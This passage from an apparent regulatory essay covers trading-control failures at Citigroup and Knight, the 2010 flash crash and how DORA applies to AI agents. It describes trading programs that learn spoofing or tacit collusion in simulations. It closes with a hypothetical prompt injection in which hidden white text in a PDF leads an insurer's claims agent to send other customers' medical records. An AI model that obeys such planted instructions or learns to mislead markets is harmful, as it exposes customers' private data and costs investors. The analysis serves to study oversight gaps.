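| Trading system suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

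Citigroup's systems therefore stopped $255 billion, or 57% of the basket, before it reached the trading algorithm. The bank sold about 0.3% of the basket, which was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. Luck and the choice of algorithm helped limit the sales. The trading system rejected the seven orders because of missing data and holiday closures, not because they were too large. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, and a faster one would probably have sold much more in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled.

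Within five minutes of the first sales, a broad index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error* reports a five-minute sell-off in Stockholm and disruption on exchanges from Paris to Warsaw. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the falls, while the German supervisor concluded that Citigroup's orders caused a market disruption. Citigroup lost $48 million.

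### Who was watching at Citigroup

The desk that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders had no staff that morning because of scheduled leave, so a team that usually handled outside clients' orders was covering for it. That team received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and did not escalate them. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it checked newswires and called other desks to find the cause of the fall.

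Another team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader had found the mistake at 9:07 on a screen that showed the desk's market exposure. The trader expected the desk to be about $1.1 billion "long", meaning it would gain if shares rose. Instead it was $800 million "short", meaning it would lose if they rose, and the short position was growing quickly. Cancelling the orders took several attempts.

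The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013. The London desk had a hard block only on each stock, set at $2 billion, so a basket of hundreds of stocks could be enormous without triggering it. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, raising the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020. It did not review the threshold again until after the incident. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the per-stock limit to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold.

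### The fines and the earlier warnings

The FCA fined the London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA on the case.

BaFin fined Citigroup's German subsidiary almost €13 million. The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to the London firm, but BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) makes clear that the subsidiary remained responsible for its trading system.

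Citigroup called the event "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", in a statement quoted by Banking Dive. That describes the typing mistake accurately, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes years of problems with the firm's trading controls. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system later involved in the 2022 event. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market.

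A separate failure in May 2021 looked more like Knight's. The London firm's router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check it thought it didn't need, and a software bug had also disabled the control against duplicate orders.

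Unlike Knight's case, Citigroup's raises the question of whether a typing mistake belongs under algorithmic trading. The category was broad enough to cover it. The PRA's rules required the firm's trading systems to prevent erroneous orders, and the PRA applied this to the order system where the trader typed as well as to the algorithm that sold the shares. The rules also required suitable limits and proper testing, but Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, without following an order through the whole chain.

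The PRA could see much of this before the crash. From 2018, it gave Citigroup repeated feedback about its controls. In March 2021, the firm assessed itself against 11 issues that the PRA had raised, found weaknesses in all of them and listed 59 things to fix. That November, less than six months before the crash, the PRA told it to commission an independent review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading. The PRA had the information and the legal powers, but Citigroup had not finished the fixes, and a new legal category might not have made it work any faster.

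### Ordinary mistakes, or trading programs treated as IT?

One reading is that these were ordinary failures of change management and trading limits. Change management means testing, checking and recording changes to live systems, and any company with important software needs it. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented Knight's losses. The FCA found that a hard block on Citigroup's basket would have cancelled the entire order. Neither fix required a new understanding of algorithms, and both firms already had a legal duty to control erroneous orders.

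The less charitable reading is that large, experienced firms left such obvious gaps because they put trading programs under operational risk and so came to treat them as IT. On this view, staff checked whether a program was running properly and called technicians when it wasn't, but nobody was responsible for monitoring the market exposure it was creating in real time.

Knight is the better evidence for this. The firm left a market emergency mainly to its technology team, which tried to repair the router when it urgently needed to be disconnected. Its compliance reviews checked that existing controls worked, but did not assess how much the firm could lose if the router went wrong. At Citigroup, the desk that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was counted as technology division staff, even though it had the authority to send suspended orders back to the market. The person who finally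 found the error saw it on a market-risk screen, not through an alert from the trading system.

However, neither the SEC nor the UK authorities concluded that the firms' internal classification of risks caused the failures, and some of the facts don't fit that explanation. Senior staff at Knight saw its positions grow, but they lacked an automatic stop and clear instructions on when to disconnect. The Citigroup team that missed the 284 alerts was an execution desk, not an IT department. Citigroup had created its other monitoring team in 2018 to meet a regulatory requirement for independent real-time monitoring.

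The second reading is therefore plausible for Knight and fairly weak for Citigroup. Even for Knight, it doesn't show that the legal category was wrong, because the Market Access Rule covered the firm's financial exposure as well as its technology. If Knight treated the router purely as IT, it was ignoring the part of the rule that covered financial exposure. The distinction would matter more for a technology governed only by IT rules. Such rules would have covered the server that Knight's technician missed, but probably not the firm's failure to link its capital limit to its orders.

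ESMA's 2026 briefing addresses both problems. ESMA does not consider an IT function able to challenge a trader independently, so a firm cannot use one as its independent monitor. The briefing also says firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops in the executing algorithm. Knight's router was in such a loop for 45 minutes.

### What supervisors found at other firms

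Knight and Citigroup are cases where controls failed, so they can't show how common weak controls are. Reviews of firms that had not suffered a disaster are better evidence of that.

In August 2020, after reviewing trading controls across the market, the PRA told firms that the industry had made too little progress. It stressed the importance of automatic blocks on large trades, 21 months before Citigroup's error. The crash prompted ESMA's 2024 review across the EU, which found that pre-trade controls were common but not always robust.

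The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more encouraging. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten principal trading firms it examined, which trade with their own money. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Knight's checks on orders leaving the firm were inadequate. The ten firms' annual self-assessments had also improved since a similar FCA review in 2018.

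The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls:

- Some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for testing and deploying algorithms.
- In certain cases, firms had not documented who was responsible for a control.
- Some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.
- Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm.

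The FCA also found that some firms mainly tested whether an algorithm operated properly, and gave more thought to misconduct, such as market manipulation, when they reviewed trades afterwards. This somewhat supports the idea that firms treat algorithms as IT, although the FCA was writing about conduct, not the size of a firm's market exposure.

These results are consistent with the view that the category contains suitable controls and that the problem is applying them. But ten firms is a small sample, and a principal trading firm differs from a bank like Citigroup. After the review, the FCA asked two of the firms to attest, or formally confirm, that they would make the required progress. It had sent no further data requests by September 2025, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

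The FCA also worked largely from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with data requests and meetings. Such documents can be wrong about the controls that matter most. In 2011, for example, Knight's compliance department discussed the Market Access Rule with business and technology staff, listed the firm's existing controls, and concluded that Knight complied.

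## Failures between firms and harm without intent

After the failures at Knight and Citigroup, supervisors could identify a firm, a weak control and a rule the firm had broken. They could not do this for most of what happened in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the main trading programs seem to have done roughly what their owners wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the same problem for AI, where it may be impossible to trace harm from several interacting agents back to any one of them.

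Rules for individual firms also work poorly when a program learns by itself to mislead other traders or to avoid competing with them. Many of the relevant laws depend on what a person intended, and perhaps nobody intended what the program did.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The standard account comes from a September 2010 report by SEC and CFTC staff and from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which studied every trading account active in the main US share index future that week. The two sources are not independent, because the staff relied partly on an early version of the paper.

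Share prices had been volatile all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk of shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

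Much of the volume on May 6 came from high-frequency traders, who bought contracts from the program and soon sold them again, often to each other. Volume was therefore a poor guide for the seller, although heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the official report.

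Trading among fast traders could make the program sell faster. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program tries to sell 3,600, even though no new investor wants them.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The futures exchange, CME, had an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds when a chain of orders was about to push the price too far. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause. After the market reopened, the E-mini rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME Group. The mutual fund's program kept selling during the recovery, so its orders alone cannot explain the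 fall.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures recovered. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several of them under its own rules, and brokers' systems sent the orders to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. CME Group pointed out that shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures began to recover. CME had an interest in drawing attention to the stock market's problems, but the official report also describes a shortage of buyers in that market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

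### Whether any program malfunctioned

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether fast traders behaved differently during the crash. They identified 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and measured second by second how these accounts' holdings changed as prices moved. They found no statistically significant change in the overall pattern while prices were falling, but the pattern did change for a larger group of slower intermediaries.

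The fast traders were also too small to absorb the sale. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the long-term sellers were trying to sell roughly 30,000 more than long-term buyers wanted. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell significantly further. Selling to limit their losses was normal for them, but it made things worse for everyone else.

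This is good evidence of an interaction failure, though the test has limits. The data covered completed trades but not cancelled orders, so the researchers could not see everything that fast traders did. They also avoided causal claims because trading and prices affect each other. And a change within the 13 minutes may have gone undetected.

The seller's program is more debatable, because it followed its instructions but a careful firm might have added a minimum price or a maximum speed. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed, identified as the seller, said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market could normally absorb such trades easily. The daily total is a poor comparison for a sale that took 20 minutes. The sale also produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini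 position that year.

Even so, a broker's usual pre-trade checks for excessive credit, absurd prices and duplicates would probably have let the orders through. The company could afford the trades, and the program split them into ordinary-sized orders near the market price.

### Rival explanations

In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". Researchers and prosecutors have since proposed several other causes.

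One is "toxic" order flow, meaning that market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) keep losing money to traders who know more than they do. If the losses get too large, the market makers withdraw. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that flow had become abnormally toxic in the hours before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume and calculates how lopsided each one is:

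imbalance = |volume started by sellers − volume started by buyers| ÷ total volume

If sellers started the trades for 35,000 of the 50,000 contracts in a bucket and buyers started the trades for the other 15,000, the imbalance is 40%. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets. A supervisor who trusted VPIN might have had time to act before the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN and the Flash Crash* found that VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. The dispute at least makes VPIN a weak trigger for a legal duty, because its value as a warning is so contested.

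Another explanation is that the links between markets broke down. A large seller of futures normally benefits from arbitrageurs, who buy the futures and immediately sell something similar elsewhere, such as a fund that tracks the same index. This connects the seller to buyers in other markets (Menkveld, 2017). Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, presented suggestive evidence that these links broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in one market. The seller traded most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown, according to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research. The official report emphasised that arbitrageurs had spread the selling from futures to shares, but both accounts could be true at different moments.

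US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London. He used a program for "spoofing", which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC, Sarao's orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But he had cancelled the orders at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, so they may have weakened the market without setting off the final collapse.

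These explanations can overlap, but they have different implications for regulation. Sarao broke the law, and a rule for individual traders could apply to him. Toxic flow, broken arbitrage, and the feedback between the selling program and the fast traders can all occur without anyone breaking the law.

### October 15, 2014

A flash event occurred in US government bonds four years later. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the 10-year Treasury fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, with no obvious cause. Retail sales figures released an hour earlier were weak, but only slightly worse than expected. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The daily range had been larger only three times since 1998, each time after important policy news.

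Staff from five US authorities examined the trading records and found no single cause of the 12-minute swing and no large order that directly explained it (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, 2015). Investors' overall positions barely changed during the swing.

The staff did find that the supply of orders had shrunk. Banks quoted less attractive prices and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Fast trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade smaller amounts. Each response was sensible protection for the firm, but together they left a thin market. Yet trading never stopped and volumes reached record highs, so a supervisor checking only that systems worked would have seen little wrong.

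Traders also cancelled an unusually large number of orders just before the swing, which slowed the futures exchange's computers, and firms traded with themselves more often than usual. The staff could not establish whether either pattern contributed to the swing.

The legal categories also left gaps. The CFTC regulated the futures, while the Treasury, the SEC and bank regulators shared responsibility for the bonds. Futures exchanges had circuit breakers, but the platforms for trading the bonds did not. Since July 2017, FINRA has required its member firms to report their Treasury trades, which gives the authorities a better record. In 2024, the SEC tried to make the largest fast trading firms register as dealers, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in November of that year.

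### Controls on the market, whoever is trading

After the 2010 crash, US regulators concentrated on limiting price moves. Within two weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a trading pause for individual shares. The US already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, but the crash had not been large enough to trigger them.

The new pauses began in June 2010. At first they stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013, the exchanges replaced them with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down". If a large company's share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Pausing every exchange together fixes the problem of orders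 going elsewhere when one exchange slows down, and the bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture.

Regulators also lowered the thresholds for market-wide pauses. Trading now first pauses when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, which happened on four days in March 2020. Regulators banned market makers from posting token quotes at prices far from the market, which had produced many of the one-cent trades. To make future investigations easier, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers in 2012 to build a single record of orders across US share markets.

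These rules apply whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sent the order. They add duties, mostly for exchanges, which were already a regulated category. Regulators did not need to define a dangerous class of algorithm or settle what had caused the crash.

The existing categories missed this failure in 2010. CME's pause worked in the futures market, but no common control covered individual shares across all the stock exchanges. The duties added afterward limited the worst effects. A supporter of a separate category could object that a circuit breaker limits the damage without preventing the interaction, and that nobody checks in advance how different firms' programs will behave together. This objection is fair, but a rule that solves the problem would be hard to write because the programs belong to competitors, who change them often.

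Trading pauses can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which are harder to price when some of the shares they hold aren't trading.

Circuit breakers respond only to large, fast price moves. In August 2007, one or more large funds that picked shares by computer had to sell quickly, which caused losses at other funds with similar holdings. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites research finding that the funds had no formal connection and the losses spread through market prices alone. The market as a whole moved much less than the affected funds did, so a market-wide circuit breaker did not help. This interaction failure lasted days, and price bands would probably miss a similar one today.

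### Rules that depend on intent

Suppose a firm trains a trading program by rewarding it for profit. During training, the program learns that placing large sell orders makes other traders lower their prices. It can then buy cheaply and cancel the sell orders. It has learned to spoof, though nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it.

US law would have difficulty with this case. The Dodd-Frank Act defines spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The main US rules against securities manipulation also generally require proof of a person's state of mind, although recklessness is sometimes enough.

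Prosecutors can often prove intent when a person has told a programmer what the software should do. In the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank ban, in 2015, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's trading software testified that Coscia wanted it to use orders as a decoy. The jury convicted Coscia. The firm in the example above gave no such instructions and only told its program to make money.

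EU law puts more weight on effects. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. An authority can impose an administrative penalty, such as a fine, without proving that anyone meant to mislead, but EU criminal law on serious market manipulation requires intent.

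This makes the EU rules a better fit for the program that learned to spoof, but only partly solves the problem. Traders legitimately cancel huge numbers of orders because prices change, so distinguishing a spoofed order from an honest one often depends on whether the trader wanted it to execute. The EU rule also has a defence for people who had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, which can make the trader's purpose relevant again.

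In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that existing rules only partly capture the risks of trading systems that learn, and call the current safeguards "perilously inadequate". That phrase seems too strong for the EU's ban on manipulation, given its wording. But Azzutti still finds significant gaps in a later doctoral thesis on EU law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024). The thesis proposes a clearer, "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, stronger liability rules and surveillance across markets. Surveillance across markets matters because a program might place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another.

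In the US, the firm could also be liable if its staff saw the pattern and left the program running, because a court might find them reckless. Regulators there can also punish a firm for poor supervision without proving that it intended to manipulate anything. Both cases against the firm are weaker when the staff had reasonable controls and the program found a strategy that the controls didn't detect.

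### Bug, predation or manipulation

A supervisor may not be able to tell from the trading data which problem it is looking at. In *Bugs, Predations or Manipulations?*, a 2016 study of high-frequency trading, the sociologist Robert Seyfert described how people in and around the markets gave incompatible explanations for the same kind of unusual event. Some saw a programming error, others saw one trader's program preying on another's, and others saw illegal manipulation. They studied the market in different ways, so more data did not necessarily bring them to agree.

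Suppose a program sends 5,000 orders in a second and cancels them all. If this is a bug, it belongs under operational risk or ICT risk, and the firm should repair the software. If the program is probing rivals for weaknesses, this may be legal, if unpleasant, competition. If the orders are meant to mislead or to slow down the exchange, they belong under market abuse. Depending on the explanation, the case could go to a different team in the firm and a different department at the supervisor, and a report filed under ICT risk might never reach the people who investigate manipulation.

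The self-trading in October 2014 raises the same question. A firm that buys from itself to make a market look busy commits an offence called wash trading. But a large firm may run dozens of programs, and two of them can trade with each other by accident, leaving similar records.

In 2014, FINRA accepted that unintentional self-trades are generally legitimate, but required firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of them when the orders come from the same algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. The supervisor can then act on the pattern without first deciding whether it is a bug or a fraud. This adds a duty within an existing category. Something similar might work for programs that learn to spoof, but the supervisor would need to know which pattern to look for.

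### Collusion without an agreement

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a harm that is harder to spot. They simulated a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value, other investors trade partly at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders.

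If one speculator trades heavily on good news, the price rises and leaves less profit for the others. All the speculators would earn more if each traded less, but each is tempted to trade more than its share. In ordinary competition they give in to this temptation, and prices come to reflect more of what they know.

The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a running estimate of how profitable different order sizes have been in different situations. It usually picks the size with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. They did this in two ways.

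When there was little random trading, the programs learned something like a threat. A surprising price move suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading heavily for a while. This made it unprofitable for any program to trade too heavily. Economists have long known that people can sustain collusion this way.

When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little about rivals' trading for the threat to work. The programs still ended up trading gently, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large order and loses money through bad luck. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and rarely places another, so the estimate may never be corrected. If the order instead makes money through good luck, the program keeps placing large orders until typical results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting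 effect than good luck, and since large orders have the most variable results, the programs tend to stop placing them. The paper calls this an "over-pruning bias".

In both cases, prices became less informative and other investors had a harder time trading without moving the price. The programs' extra profits come at those investors' expense.

Later research suggests the results depend on the setting. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes two follow-up papers from 2026. In one, learning programs sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable, and sometimes learned to ride price bubbles together. In the other, programs that could plan ahead learned to create and exploit bubbles when many investors followed price trends.

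This evidence comes from simulations with a small number of programs. A real market has many more competitors, who might enter and take the excess profits. Supervisors have not publicly established a case of this kind in a securities market, but that is only weak reassurance because such cases would be hard to detect. The programs' individual orders look normal, and supervisors would have to know what competitive prices should have been.

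Neither the EU nor the US has a rule that clearly applies. Competition law in both places generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms, and it is usually legal for a firm to watch its rivals and independently decide not to compete hard. The EU's wording on manipulation also fits poorly, because a small, genuine order is hard to describe as a misleading signal.

The law relies heavily on evidence of communication, as a case from the 1990s shows. Dealers on Nasdaq, a US stock market, avoided quoting many share prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The US Justice Department found that dealers had telephoned and pressured others who broke this convention. Learning programs can enforce a similar convention without contacting each other.

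The law deliberately leaves people free to coordinate silently, so some would say there is no regulatory gap when programs do it. But lawmakers could tolerate silent coordination because people find it difficult, especially when there are many of them. That reason disappears if programs turn out to do it easily in real markets. At the moment the evidence supports monitoring and further experiments more than it supports a new offence.

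### What the trading categories caught

| Failure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's runaway or mistaken orders | Caught | Knight and Citigroup already had duties to control their orders, and applied them badly |
| Sudden crash in individual US shares | Caught late | Exchanges had no common pause for individual shares until after the 2010 crash |
| Spoofing ordered by a person | Caught late | Congress banned it by name in July 2010, and prosecutors charged Sarao in 2015 |
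| Sudden swing in US government bonds | Partly uncaught | Supervisors have better records, but many fast traders are still outside the dealer category |
| Manipulation that a program learns by itself | Partly uncaught | EU rules cover misleading effects, while US rules mostly depend on a person's state of mind |
| Losses that spread slowly among similar funds | Still uncaught | Each fund controls its own risk, and prices may move too slowly for a circuit breaker |
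| Collusion without an agreement | Still uncaught | No order breaks a rule, and competition law looks for coordination between firms |

A separate category for algorithms would not automatically have caught the failures in the last two rows. If lawmakers had included only the usual duties to test programs, limit orders and install kill switches, every firm involved could have complied. To detect and address these failures, a supervisor would need to compare positions and behaviour across firms, and lawmakers would need to decide when a harmful result is enough to require action, even if nobody broke a rule or meant any harm.

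## What ICT risk covers when the system is an AI agent

ICT risk is the obvious category for an AI agent that pays insurance claims. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading don't apply to the agent, because it doesn't trade. The EU defined ICT risk in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial firms.

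Suppose an insurer has an agent handle its small claims. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the customer's policy, and pays the valid ones without asking anyone. Whether DORA covers the ways this could go wrong depends mainly on its broad definition of ICT risk and its narrower definition of an ICT-related incident.

### The two definitions

The definition of ICT risk starts with "any reasonably identifiable circumstance". This could be an attack, a software fault, a flood or a badly written instruction, as long as a firm could reasonably have identified it. An insurer could hardly argue today that it couldn't have known an agent might make mistakes.

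The circumstance must also relate to the use of network and information systems. DORA takes this term from the NIS2 Directive, a general EU cybersecurity law that defines such systems very broadly. They include any device, or group of connected devices, that runs a program to process digital data automatically, as well as the data itself. The computers that run the claims agent therefore qualify.

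Next, the circumstance must be one that may compromise the "security" of the systems themselves, a tool or process that depends on technology, the firm's operations and processes, or its provision of services. Finally, it must do this by producing adverse effects "in the digital or physical environment", which excludes very little.

The difficult word is "security". In NIS2, the security of a system is its ability to resist events that may compromise four properties of its data or services:

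- Availability means that people can use the data or service when they need it.
- Authenticity means that it really comes from where it appears to come from.
- Integrity means, roughly, that nothing has corrupted it or altered it without permission.
- Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see it.

None of these properties obviously requires a decision to be correct. DORA also doesn't define what it means to compromise the security of an "operation" or a "process", as opposed to a system.

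An ICT-related incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan. It must compromise the security of the firm's network and information systems and harm either one of the four properties of data or the services the firm provides.

The definition of an incident is narrower than the definition of ICT risk. A threat to the firm's operations can be an ICT risk, but the resulting event is an incident only if it also compromises the security of the systems. A firm could therefore have to manage a risk without having to report the harm it causes.

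### What the definitions trigger

Most of DORA's duties apply all the time, before anything has gone wrong. The firm's board has ultimate responsibility for them.

| Duty | What DORA requires | What this could mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List hardware and software, and map how they depend on each other | Record the agent, its model and every system it can read or change |
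| Protection | Limit access to what approved tasks need, and test and approve changes | Let the agent see claims but not the payroll |
| Detection | Find anomalous activity promptly and set thresholds for alerts | Alert staff if payments suddenly double |
| Recovery | Keep backups and tested plans for continuing important services | Have staff ready to process claims by hand |
| Testing | Test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year | Try the agent on unusual and malicious claims |
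| Incident reports | Record all ICT-related incidents and report major ones | Report a failure if it meets the definition and the thresholds |
| Supplier oversight | Check suppliers, keep a register of contracts and plan how to leave | Prepare for the AI company to change or withdraw its model |

A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or services, or if performing it badly would seriously impair the firm's compliance with the law. Paying claims probably qualifies at most insurers. At least every three years, some firms must hire testers to imitate real attackers on their live systems.

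An insurer that buys its AI agent from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. The EU authorities can also designate the most important technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

A few of the permanent duties come close to requiring that systems make good decisions. Systems must be reliable and have enough capacity to process data accurately, and firms must monitor how systems function as well as how secure they are. A supervisor could cite these duties against an insurer whose agent often misreads claims. However, DORA treats accuracy as a matter of capacity, alongside coping with peak volumes, so the accuracy requirement is weak support for a duty to check whether each payment was right.

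### BaFin's guidance of December 2025

In 2025 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, a guide to the ICT risks of using AI in financial firms. The guide explains how BaFin thinks DORA applies to AI. BaFin wrote it mainly for banks and insurers and based it partly on conversations with firms.

BaFin calls the guide voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations and gives no binding interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) also describes it as non-binding, but summarises it as saying that firms "must" fully embed AI systems in their existing ICT frameworks. Both descriptions can be right, because firms may ignore the guide but must still meet their duties under DORA.

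The guide begins with the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions varying degrees of autonomy and a possible ability to adapt after deployment. BaFin reasons that every AI system is also a network and information system. It treats an AI system as a combination of hardware, software and infrastructure that contains a complex mathematical model, and it classes the model as a software asset. The guide expressly leaves out autonomy and adaptability. It also leaves out the model's mathematical method and data, and how firms develop and validate it.

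This limit is sensible for a guide to ICT risk, and BaFin states it openly. But autonomy is the main difference between an agent and other software. The guide therefore supports putting an agent's computers, code and suppliers under DORA, but provides little evidence about whether DORA can also deal with the agent's choices.

BaFin also argues that ICT risks come from how an AI system fits into a firm's technology, not from which part of the business uses it. By this reasoning, an agent that pays claims and an assistant that drafts letters have the same kinds of ICT risk. BaFin still expects more control over AI in a critical function than over an assistant that people fully supervise and that plays no part in decisions.

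Some of BaFin's practical advice would suit agents well. It recommends that firms log an AI system's decisions where the risk justifies it, set thresholds for misbehaviour in important systems, and watch in real time for unexpected patterns of decisions. It also warns that large language models are harder to test than software written for one purpose, and that a supplier may change its model without telling customers.

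In the guide's case study, a financial firm wants a language model to help its staff write texts, e-mails and presentations. BaFin compares the risks of running the model on the firm's own machines, in the firm's own part of a cloud service, and outside that part. In the last arrangement, the main risk is that the firm's data reaches the model's supplier.

When discussing this assistant, BaFin lists hallucinations, which are convincing but false statements by a model, among the challenges that are not directly ICT-relevant. That is fair for a writing assistant, since an employee can correct a false sentence before sending the e-mail. But if a claims agent hallucinates a policy clause and then pays, nobody can correct the mistake before the payment.

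BaFin's 38-page guide never mentions AI agents. It comes closest in a sentence on insurers that use AI to support their claims staff, for example by paying small claims automatically. BaFin offers this as an example of how firms use AI and doesn't analyse it further. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* observes that financial firms are integrating AI into their decision-making structures, so the gap between the case study and practice may be growing.

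BaFin concludes that DORA's provisions are sufficient for an effective ICT risk-management framework for AI systems, but it considered only ICT risks. It also points out a limit that matters for agents: DORA protects the integrity of data but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as accuracy and completeness.

### The European authorities' statement of July 2026

The European Supervisory Authorities are the EU's three financial supervisors, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets. Their joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), calls DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for tackling the risks of highly capable AI models.

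The statement is mainly about attackers. The authorities worry that criminals will use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than firms can fix them, perhaps at many firms at once. They encourage firms to install security fixes sooner, monitor systems continuously, restrict access and protect their backups. An annex gives examples but adds no requirements.

Parts of the statement do apply to a firm's own agents. The authorities want firms to include AI components in their inventories and to review their risk limits in light of their internal use of advanced models. But they don't discuss an agent that makes bad decisions while the systems involved work properly. Their confidence in DORA is therefore good evidence that they see no need for a new category for AI-assisted cyber-attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether they would need one for agents' decisions.

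Since neither document deals with agents directly, the better test is to apply DORA's wording to particular failures.

### An agent hijacked by hidden instructions

A customer sends the insurer a repair bill as a PDF. The file also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach ten other customers' medical records to the reply, and the claims agent follows it.

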